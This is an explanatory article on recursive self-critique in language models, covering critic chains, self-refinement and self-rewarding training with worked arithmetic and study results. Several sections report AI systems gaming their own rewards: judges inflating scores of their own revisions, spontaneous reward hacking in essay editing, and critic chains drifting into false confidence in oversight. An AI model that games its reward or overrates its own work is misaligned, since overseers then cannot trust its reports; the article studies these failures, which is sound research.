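# Recursive self-critique in learned critics: drift, self-reference and opaque outputs

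## What is a learned critic, and how does it come to judge itself?

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that judges outputs using what it learned in training rather than a fixed rule. Its judgement may be a score, a verdict such as "correct", or a written critique. For example, a language model that reads a sum and points out a wrong digit is a learned critic, but a calculator that checks the same sum is not, because it follows a fixed rule. Developers of large language models use learned critics to filter training data, choose between candidate answers and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. This kind of training adjusts a model's weights (its internal numbers) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

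A critic becomes self-referential when it judges its own answers, its own earlier critiques, or the work of a model that shares its weights. This saves human labour, but the critic lacks the independence of an outside reader because it has to find mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. Researchers study when this self-critique loop corrects errors and when it preserves or multiplies them.

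### Critics, judges and value functions

The policy is the model whose answers the critic judges. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything an agent has seen and done so far to a distribution over its next action. For a language model, the next action is the next piece of text. In self-critique, the policy is the critic itself or a copy of it.

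Critics have different names depending on their job. A reward model produces the score that reinforcement learning tries to raise. The classic kind learns from human feedback and outputs only that score. A judge gives a verdict or a score, and is called "reference-free" if it isn't shown a correct answer. A commit-first judge must write its own answer before it may use the one it is judging. A verifier only decides whether a solution is correct. One language model can do all of these jobs when given different prompts.

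The value function, an older component of reinforcement learning, is also called a "critic". It outputs a number that predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect. For example, if an addition earns 1 when correct and 0 when not, a value function might output 0.7 halfway through, which means it predicts that about 70% of attempts that begin this way will succeed. The number doesn't include a reason or show which digit is wrong. A critic that writes text can do both, which helps whoever has to revise the answer. But the text can itself be wrong, for example by giving a false reason for a correct verdict, and a critic can judge it in turn.

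### Four loops around one sum

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to add two six-digit numbers and to criticise the results. One of their examples gives 505579 + 900050 as 1505629, when the true sum is 1405629. A critique identifies one wrong digit by its position from the right and gives the correct value, in this case that the digit at index 6 should be 4.

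In self-refinement, a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it, for one or more rounds. The critique is added to the prompt and affects the next answer, but the weights don't change, so a new conversation about the same problem starts with the same weakness. Saunders and colleagues compare refinement with and without a critique to see whether the critique contributes anything. Their critique task asks the model for a flaw even when the answer is perfect, but a separate yes-or-no task can first check whether the answer has any flaws and so whether to request a critique.

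A calculator's result could serve as an external anchor in this loop, meaning evidence of correctness that does not come from the model being judged. Other examples are a test run, a known answer or an expert's label. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists critique grounded in a tool, self-critique under a different prompt and critique by a separate model. It also distinguishes loops that stop when a critic finds the draft good enough from those that stop only when an outside check passes. An external anchor can therefore be used in the critique, the stopping rule or both.

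The critique may be wrong. Suppose it gives 5 as the correct digit at index 3. A second pass takes the question, the answer and the critique, and judges the critique: the tens column gives 7 + 5 = 12, which carries 1 into the hundreds, where 5 + 0 + 1 = 6. The 6 in the answer was right, and the critique left out the carry. This critique of a critique is written C2. A judgement of C2 is C3, and again only text changes.

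Researchers define the C2 task differently. Saunders and colleagues ask for a yes or no on whether the critique is valid and helpful. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, supply a question, two responses and two critiques, and ask for a rationale and a final answer. A model could misjudge both critiques and still answer correctly by solving the problem itself. The anchor at this level is a label on the critique, from an expert or from a rule. For addition, Saunders and colleagues could write programs that do every task correctly: computing the sum, detecting a flaw, writing the critique and judging the critique.

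In self-rewarding training, a model's verdicts on its own answers change its weights. The model writes several answers to the sum and scores them, and a training step makes the highly scored answers more probable. This improves the model at such sums if it scores the correct answer, 1405629, highest, but teaches it the mistake if it scores 1505629 highest. The altered weights then produce both the next answers and the next verdicts. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, mention one such method, called Self-Rewarding, and observe that most such frameworks improve the answers rather than the judge. On problems with known answers, the training can be anchored by basing the reward on the known answer instead of the judge's verdict.

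The training step itself can take several forms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. The judge marks one answer as chosen and another as rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Writing π for the model, π₀ for the frozen copy, y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, DPO minimises

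−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. DPO needs no separate reward model. It also discards the margin: an answer that won by a hair and one that won by a mile produce the same kind of pair.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. If the model writes four answers to the sum, the judge gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the accepted answers more probable and the others less probable. (GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group.) Because the group average serves as the baseline, developers don't need to train a value function to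 provide one. When the judge accepts all four answers, every difference is zero and the judge's scores contribute nothing to the update.

A model can improve at sums this way without improving as a judge, so the last loop trains the judging. The model writes two judgements of the answer 1505629, one that accepts it and one that rejects it because of the digit at index 6. The same model then acts as a meta-judge, a model that grades a judge's judgements (for a verifier, the usual name is meta-verifier). It picks the better of the two, and DPO can train the model on the pair, changing its weights and, in particular, how it will judge next time. In Meta-Rewarding, as Silva and colleagues describe it, one model alternates between answering, judging and meta-judging.

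In their account of Self-Rationalization, a related method, the preferred judgement in each pair can come from a comparison with the true answer, from a meta-judge, or from a majority vote among the model's own judgements. The training is the same in all three cases, but only the comparison with the true answer provides an outside anchor.

### Why let a model judge itself?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains against that reward model. The human labels this requires are scarce. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF usually requires tens of thousands of preference labels, and that changing the objective requires new ones. A model can produce labels for only the cost of the computation.

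The other reason is the belief that checking is easier than producing. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for "many tasks" in their research programme, and support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once takes exponential time in the worst case with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They add that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than giving it, but that judging is easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

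Addition is close to that boundary. Checking 1405629 from scratch takes about as much work as adding the numbers. Checking the claim that the digit at index 6 should be 4 requires only two columns, because 5 + 9 ends in 4 and the next lower column, 0 + 0, cannot produce a carry. Saunders and colleagues chose their synthetic tasks partly for this property, and Wen and colleagues extend the idea, hypothesizing that each further level of critique is easier than the one below it. However, a critique that finds no fault doesn't point to a particular column, so confirming it requires checking the whole sum.

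When one model both answers and criticises, checking may be easier than answering but still not be independent of it. Saunders and colleagues trained each model jointly on both tasks so that neither role would have an advantage in capability, and they expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the answerer "knows" about. By the same reasoning, the critic should also miss mistakes that the answerer does not "know" about. A second look can catch a slip, but if the model's weights encode a false rule for carrying digits in arithmetic, the model will apply that rule again even if the check is easy.

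### From assisting people to replacing their labels

The early proposals kept a person involved in evaluation. Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a user first trains an agent by giving feedback on its work. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, which helps with the next. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user would rely on helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The proposal allowed all these agents to share parameters, or even to be copies of one agent, which would already make the evaluation self-referential. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors at one level would grow at the next or whether training could reduce them.

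Four years later Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI built a critic to help human evaluators. They collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages, with human demonstrations of critiques and refinements, and trained models to imitate them. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labellers who worked alone. This supports using critiques to aid human judgement, but it doesn't show that a model can do without that judgement.

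Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, used a model instead of people to label harm, but kept human labels for helpfulness. The developers wrote roughly ten principles and had a model criticise and revise its own replies according to them. In one example, the model first helps a user break into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises this as an invasion of privacy and revises the reply to advise against it. Fine-tuning on the final revisions built the results of this process into the model's weights. In a second stage, the model used the principles to choose between pairs of replies. The developers trained a preference model on these choices and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm, but Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions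 are made.

This second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two forms, one in which the language model labels preferences for a separate reward model, as in Constitutional AI, and one in which it supplies the reward directly while the policy trains.

### Two recent systems

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, used the direct form for tasks such as creative writing. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt and then ranks them itself, in pairs, against written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference datasets, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning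 with responses to tasks that have checkable answers. These updates are the external anchor. Moonshot believes they also improve the critic's judgement of essays and stories, and the anchor's value for those tasks depends on whether they do.

K2's training rule is related to GRPO. For each response, it penalises the squared difference between (r − r̄) and τ log(π/π_old), where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and π and π_old are the response's new and old probabilities. The difference is zero when log(π/π_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ, so a response that scores above its group's average should become more probable, and a smaller τ allows a larger change.

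DeepSeek merged the roles further. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the conventional reward model, which returns only a score, with the policy network itself. The network serves as a "generative reward model" that evaluates responses with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. The outside evidence for these tasks is a small, diverse set of human annotations, while simple rules and test cases still cover tasks that are easy to check. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but it is assessing its own system.

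### Words for what can go wrong

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a policy answers 100 sums, 60 of them correctly, and the judge accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Its false-positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Here it is 60% minus 60%, or zero. The gap can be zero even when the judge makes many errors, because wrongly accepted answers offset wrongly rejected ones, in this case 10 of each.

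False positives matter more in training than in a one-off check, because every wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a reward. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. If a judge tends to accept wrong sums that come with long, tidy working, training will produce more long, tidy working. Leike and colleagues call this kind of exploitation "reward gaming" and reserve "reward tampering" for interference with the process that computes the reward, such as changing the code.

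"Instability", "collapse" and "opaque" name different failures, and a critic can have one without the others. Instability includes critic drift, a change in how the critic scores the same outputs as training proceeds. For example, a critic might give the answer 1505629 a 2 out of 10 early on and an 8 out of 10 later. Collapse is a loss of variety or discrimination, so that nearly all answers or nearly all scores become the same. A critic that gives every sum 10 out of 10 has collapsed but is stable. A critique is opaque if a reader cannot use it to check the verdict, because it is unreadable or empty. A critic might correctly reject 1505629 every time with the remark that the calculation lacks rigour, and the reader would still not know which digit to change.

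## Does a critique of a critique catch more errors?

The case for adding levels rests on the hypothesis that each level of critique is easier than the one below it. Wen and colleagues reason that checking a critique should be easier than writing one, just as checking an answer is easier than producing one. In their example, someone reviewing a long mathematical proof from scratch has to find the weak step, while someone who reads a critique of it already knows which steps matter. They compare this to a manager who evaluates a subordinate's assessment instead of going through the details. If the hypothesis holds at every level, people could supervise a model whose answers are too hard for them to judge directly.

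### How the chain works

The chain begins with two responses to one question. A critic reads both, writes a rationale and gives its own answer. A C2 judge then reads two such critiques, and a C3 judge reads two C2 judgements. Each judge also sees everything from the earlier levels.

Each level therefore takes more work than the last. A critique requires three pieces of work (two responses and the critique itself), a C2 judgement requires five, and a C3 judgement requires seven. A longer chain might do better only because more work went into it, so Wen and colleagues compare each level with a majority vote that uses the same amount of work at a lower level. They compare a C2 judgement with a vote among five responses, and with a vote among three critiques of the same two responses.

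They also use a "naive" vote, which pools the answers already given at the levels below, to test whether the top judge adds anything. This is an easy test for a first critique, because only the two responses vote. When the responses disagree, the vote is decided at random, so on average it scores the same as a single response, and the equal-effort vote is harder to beat.

### People judging people

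Wen and colleagues first tested the chain on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators. There were five tasks, each with 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the better of the two equal-effort votes.

| Task | Response | Critique | C2 | Best equal-effort vote below C2 |
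|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| University English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level in every task. Wen and colleagues extended two of the tasks to C3, where accuracy reached 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English. Participants also became more confident, and in most tasks they worked faster. For example, they took 17.8 minutes to answer a Chinese reading question but 10.3 minutes to judge one at C2.

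Most of the improvement disappears in a comparison with an equal-effort vote. C2 beats the best vote by four points in mathematics, by between one and two points in figure puzzles and civil service reasoning, and by almost nothing in the other two tasks. With 64 questions, each is worth 1.6 points, so only the mathematics lead is more than about one question. C3 does somewhat better, leading by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English. These leads are still two or three questions, on tests where an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about five points.

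Voting sometimes took more time than the critique chain. Five responses to a Chinese reading question took about 89 minutes in total, whereas a full C2 chain took about 74 minutes and scored higher than the vote among responses.

There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying these results to self-critique. The score depends only on the final answer, so a C2 judge may do better simply because they have two worked answers and two reviews to draw on, even if judging a critique is no easier. Participants also received questions at random across levels, so they usually judged other people's work, whereas a model that judges its own critiques can't draw on a different person's knowledge.

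### People judging a model's critiques

The proposal is meant for cases where the model is better than its supervisor, so Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family answered them, one with 7 billion parameters (weights) and one with 72 billion. The models also wrote every critique except the last, which a person wrote.

| Task and model | Person alone | Critique | C2 | C3 |
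|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The first critique brings by far the largest gain, which isn't surprising, since people who struggled with a question could now read two answers from a model that was better at it. It is more useful to compare their accuracy with the model's own. In mathematics, people answered 43.8% of questions correctly alone and the larger model answered 63.3%, but people who judged the model's responses reached 68.8%, so they added something the model lacked.

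The pattern is less regular above the first critique. In three of the four cases, C2 improves on the first critique but C3 falls below C2. In the fourth, C2 is worse than the first critique and C3 is the best of all. People outscored the model at the same job in six of eight comparisons at the critique and C2 levels. Wen and colleagues give no equal-effort vote for these experiments, so the results don't show whether the extra levels were worth the extra effort.

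Research on debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, suggests when such help might matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes earlier results as mixed. Some look positive, especially where the debaters can bring out evidence the judge cannot otherwise see, but the effects are small or absent in some settings where a weak judge can already see the problem. The critique chain is closer to the second case, because the judge sees the question at every level. A critique can direct attention to a step, but it doesn't supply new evidence. Debaters must also oppose each other, while a C2 judge may reject both critiques or accept what they agree on.

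### Models judging models

In early tests with models filling every role, a range of models was tried on several datasets. In most settings, neither the first critique nor the higher-level critiques clearly beat the original responses. Wen and colleagues, who ran the tests, concluded that current models struggle with recursive critique.

They then looked more closely at questions each model found hard, using Google's Gemma2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, two small models from 2024. On MATH (competition problems), accuracy rose a little at every level, from 22.8% to 26.1%, 26.9% and 27.3% for Gemma2, and from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% for Qwen2.5. Most of that gain came from the first critique. On GPQA (graduate-level science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), the critique of the critique (C2) scored below the first critique for both models.

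A later version of the paper moves these results to an appendix and replaces the main experiments with new ones that vary the critic's strength. Wen and colleagues report that critique chains help when the critic is weaker than the model it judges, and that direct critique works better when the critic is stronger. This supports their original aim of letting weak supervisors oversee strong models. The new results don't settle whether critique chains help in self-critique, where the critic and the model it judges are equally strong.

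The new experiments also change the task. The critic must choose the better of two responses, and the C2 judge must choose the better of two critiques, with A and B as the only options. The chain's final answer must therefore be one of the two original answers, so if both are wrong, adding levels cannot correct them. If a model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two responses is right in 51% of cases, which is the most a perfect chain could score.

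### When the inputs agree

The older experiments let the judge give its own answer, so they can show whether higher levels correctly answer questions that the lower levels got wrong. Wen and colleagues sorted the hard questions by whether the judge's two inputs were both right, both wrong or split.

| Judge and inputs | Critique | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, both right | 64.3 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
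| Gemma2, split | 42.3 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| Gemma2, both wrong | 13.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5, both right | 98.4 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5, split | 55.5 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5, both wrong | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Gemma2 changes fewer right answers to wrong ones at each level, but it also corrects fewer wrong answers. Qwen2.5 almost never disagrees with two matching verdicts at any level.

One explanation is deference to consensus. Suppose that a judge copies its inputs with probability d when they agree, and otherwise works alone and is right with probability s. It will be right in d + (1 − d)s of cases when both inputs are right, and in (1 − d)s of cases when both are wrong. The difference between these two rates is d. For Gemma2, d is 51% for the first critique, 85% for C2 and 90% for C3, while s is 28%, 32% and 27%. On this reading, at higher levels the model copied more often but was no better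 at solving the questions.

The calculation assumes that two wrong inputs give the same wrong answer, but they may differ. It also treats the questions in each row as equally hard, and they probably aren't. A question that two critics have failed on is probably harder than one that only two first attempts failed on, so recoveries would become rarer at higher levels even if the judge ignored its inputs. The table is consistent with deference but can't prove it. A better test would be to show the judge the same question twice, once with two right answers planted and once with two wrong ones.

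The split cases matter more for the value of the chain. A judge that copies its inputs when they agree and picks at random when they don't will score the same as a single input, because it gets all the cases where both are right and half of the split ones. To do better, it has to pick the right side of a split more than half the time or, when its inputs agree, correct more wrong answers than it overturns right ones. Qwen2.5 picks the right side 55.5% of the time at the first critique. If 40% of cases are split, that adds about two points. At C3, it picks the right side 52.3% of the time, which would add less than one point for the same share of split cases.

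These rates are better than they look, because the models got most of these questions wrong when they answered alone. Solving the question again would usually have led them to choose the wrong answer. Comparing two answers helped the critics somewhat, but not enough to support a long chain of critiques.

### What the choice of hard questions does

Wen and colleagues defined a hard question as one the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, but less than 70% of the time. This definition affects the results.

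Selecting hard questions by the model's own attempts makes the first critique look better than it is. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time. In about 35% of sets of ten attempts, it will get six or fewer right by chance, and the question will count as hard. Its recorded accuracy in those sets averages 54%. A critic that ignored the responses and solved the question afresh would score 70%, and so appear to gain 16 points. This applies if the attempts used to select the questions also supplied the response scores, as the description suggests. The selection can't explain small gains from one level of critique to the next in the same way.

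The selection also weakens the voting baseline, so a critic can beat it without being good at critique. Majority voting helps when a model is usually right, but here the model is usually wrong, so voting tends to lower accuracy. On GPQA, for example, Gemma2 scored 19.7% with single responses and 16.2% with a vote.

Finally, the selection removes every question that the model never answered correctly. In the experiments with human judges, Wen and colleagues likewise dropped questions on which the model was always right or always wrong, because uniform answers leave nothing to compare. This is a sensible way to study how critics choose between answers, but it excludes the mistakes that a model makes every time, which self-critique is most likely to miss.

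### Errors that every level shares

Several levels of critique are appealing because multiplying small probabilities gives an even smaller one. If each of three levels misses 30% of errors, their misses are independent, and an error gets through only when all three miss it, then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of errors get through.

Now suppose that 20% of errors lie in a blind spot common to all three levels, perhaps because the same weights encode the same false belief. Each level still misses 30% of errors overall, so it misses 12.5% of those outside the blind spot (10 of the remaining 80 in every 100). The share that gets through all three levels is

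0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

or about 20.2%. With two levels it would be 21.3%, and with infinitely many it would still be 20%. Someone who measured only each level's miss rate would find 30% in both cases, and couldn't tell whether the chain let through 2.7% of errors or 20.2%.

Even this overstates how many errors the chain catches, because it assumes that one objection at any level is enough to stop an error. In Wen and colleagues' protocol, the top judge decides and can overrule a correct objection from a lower level. Letting any level reject an answer would prevent this, but it would also reject more correct answers. If each level wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, independently of the others, three levels together reject 27%.

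Some evidence suggests that a model judging its own answers tends to miss errors that come from its misconceptions. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* reports that larger models were better at judging their own answers to school mathematics problems, but that models of every size did little better than chance on TruthfulQA. The proposed explanation is that wrong answers in mathematics mostly come from slips in reasoning or calculation, which the model can catch on review, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from misconceptions that also mislead the critic.

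This seems to conflict with the hard-question results, in which TruthfulQA showed the largest gain from a first critique, from about 25% to 40% for both models. Question selection may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues excluded questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, which removed those where it consistently repeats a misconception. The model answered the remaining questions correctly some of the time, so a critic could find the right answer.

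If shared weights cause the problem, a different model should make a better critic. The Decoder describes RealCritic, a test that scores a critique by whether it leads to a corrected answer. It was developed by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Alibaba's Qwen team. Most models struggled when they criticised their own work, though OpenAI's o1-mini usually improved. All of the models improved when they criticised each other's work. This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but another model may also help simply because it is better at the task. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee independence, since some errors transfer between families of judges.

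### Agreement without accuracy

The results for Gemma2 and Qwen2.5 show why agreement between levels is a poor sign of accuracy. Gemma2 at C3 was right 92.8% of the time when both of its inputs were right, and wrong 97.3% of the time when both were wrong. A supervisor who saw only that the levels agreed would have had little way to tell the two cases apart.

This becomes more serious if developers use the upper levels to check or train the lower ones. The judges can grow more consistent with each other while their shared standard moves away from human judgement, a risk known as meta-evaluation drift. Suppose that a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, that 80% are correct, and that the levels above almost always confirm the judge's verdicts. Later, only 60% of the answers are correct, but the judge still accepts 80% and the upper levels still confirm its verdicts. The gap between the acceptance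 rate and the share of correct answers has grown from zero to 20 points without any change in the acceptance or confirmation rates.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge part of this danger, warning that recursive critique could create false confidence in oversight and that someone could design answers to get past a chain of critics. Adding a C4 judge with the same weights would not reveal either problem. Developers would need an external check, such as expert labels on a random sample that includes answers every level approved. Experts can also label critiques to help train a meta-verifier, but they have to keep adding labels as the model changes, because each round of training can produce mistakes that the earlier labels did not cover.

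## Why does revising an answer against one's own critique stall or backfire?

A chain of critiques ends in a verdict, but in self-refinement the model then rewrites its answer. A mistaken critique can therefore mislead a reader and also cause the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How one round can lose a right answer

Each round consists of an answer, a critique and a revision, after which a stopping rule determines whether there is another round. The rule may be a fixed number of rounds, a remark in the critique that nothing needs changing, or a score. Every step after the first puts a correct answer at risk. The critic may report a fault that isn't there, particularly if it is prompted to find one. The reviser may introduce an error into a correct part of the answer while rewriting another part. The stopping rule may trigger another round when the answer needs no more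 work, or keep the last draft when an earlier one was better.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a round of self-critique breaks 10% of the right answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. The model loses 7 correct answers and gains 6, which leaves 69. Self-critique is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one, but it still lowers the score because the model started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

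Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes this as a formula. If a is the share of answers that are right at the start, r the share of wrong answers repaired and h the share of right answers broken, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

A round of revision improves accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's starting accuracy, r is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. For a model that starts at 70% accuracy, r must be more than 2.3 times h. For one that starts at 95%, r must be more than 19 times h.

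Zhang measured how often revision repaired wrong answers and broke right ones in a range of models with published weights. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered only 17.4% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) correctly. Revision repaired 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones, raising its accuracy by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) correctly. Revision also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had so few wrong answers to repair.

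Across 29 models and three tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-test combinations, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. In a separate comparison of five prompts on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change made more correct answers wrong than they corrected.

### Early gains and where they came from

The loop of answering, criticising and revising became popular with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which gave one model a separate prompt for each step. Each prompt contained worked examples, and the examples of feedback named a phrase to change and how to change it. The model received all its earlier drafts and critiques and could revise up to four times.

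On seven tasks, the loop improved results by about 20 points on average. In comparisons judged by people or automatic measures, GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of the time and its first replies 25.4%. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Specific feedback mattered in some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

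In mathematics the loop stalled, and none of the three main models gained more than 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have passed at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the loop could also backfire. They asked models to answer, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped once the model's answer matched the known correct answer. In the other, the model decided when to stop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

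| Model and test | First answer | One round alone | Two rounds alone | Stopped by known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Checking against the known answer stops the loop as soon as the model is right. Correct answers are therefore never revised, so h is zero and revision can only help. On a multiple-choice test, each wrong answer also rules out an option. Earlier studies that reported large gains had used known answers in this way, and Huang and colleagues found that the gains vanished without them.

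GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell so far that one round of revision must have made at least half of its right answers wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. GPT-4 changed its answers less often. It answered only 200 questions per test, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 correct answers.

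Huang and colleagues had two further objections to the earlier gains. First, the comparisons did not hold effort equal, a problem that also affects the critique chains of Wen and colleagues. Copies of one model debating a problem reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, but a simple majority vote among nine responses reached 88.2%. Second, in the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

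A weak first prompt could also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point gain. The model scored 17.4% before revision on a test where GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% three years earlier, which suggests that something about the first attempt lowered its score. Zhang warns that the settings differ in their prompts and in how the software extracts answers. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision because the rule for applying changes had kept every answer it could parse.

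### When only the model's own score rises

A stopping rule based on the model's own score has a different problem. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*Pride and Prejudice*, 2024) had six models translate, write sentences from given concepts and solve mathematics problems, then refine their work for up to ten rounds. Each model kept only revisions that it scored higher than the previous draft. They defined self-bias as the average of the model's score minus the true score.

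The translation scale ran from −25 to 0, with 0 being perfect. A graduate student rated a sample of translations from Yoruba into English. GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 points on the first drafts to 14.6 after ten rounds, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations did not measurably improve in the student's ratings, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency.

One source sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both the human rater and GPT-4 scored the translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 described the rats as "non-diabetic" but still wrote that they had developed diabetes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its translation a perfect 0.

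Part of this growth would occur even if the model had no preference for its own writing, because keeping the higher-scoring draft favors drafts whose scores are too high. Suppose every draft is equally good, and the model scores each one a point too high or a point too low with equal probability. The first draft's average error is zero. If the model keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts, the kept score is too high in three cases out of four, and the average error is half a point. After ten revisions, the average error is almost one point.

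Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a model chose among separate answers instead of revising one. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.8 points for a single translation and 20.9 points for the one it scored highest out of 32. This matters when developers use such choices for training.

Selection doesn't fully explain the bias. In another test, the models paraphrased a different system's translations without being asked to improve them or choosing between drafts, and their bias still increased. The paraphrases were worse on average, but the models scored them as better, which suggests that they also favour text in their own style.

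Feedback based on the right answer reversed the trend. Xu and colleagues used a separate scoring model that compared each draft with a reference translation and marked each error's location, type and severity, but didn't supply the correction. All three models tested this way kept improving. In the mouse example, GPT-4 could already write a good translation but couldn't find the errors in its own draft. Once the scoring model marked them, GPT-4's translation went from −11 to −2 and then −1 on the human scale.

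*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of gap in essay editing, where no single right answer exists. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, revised and scored 23 human-written college application essays over five rounds, using a written rubric and a ten-point scale. Three people with a background in the humanities graded each version by the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

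With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stopped improving and then fell in the last round. This is reward hacking without any training. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also gave the essays to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the editing history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because the fresh copy had the same weights, so the text that author and judge had both read mattered too.

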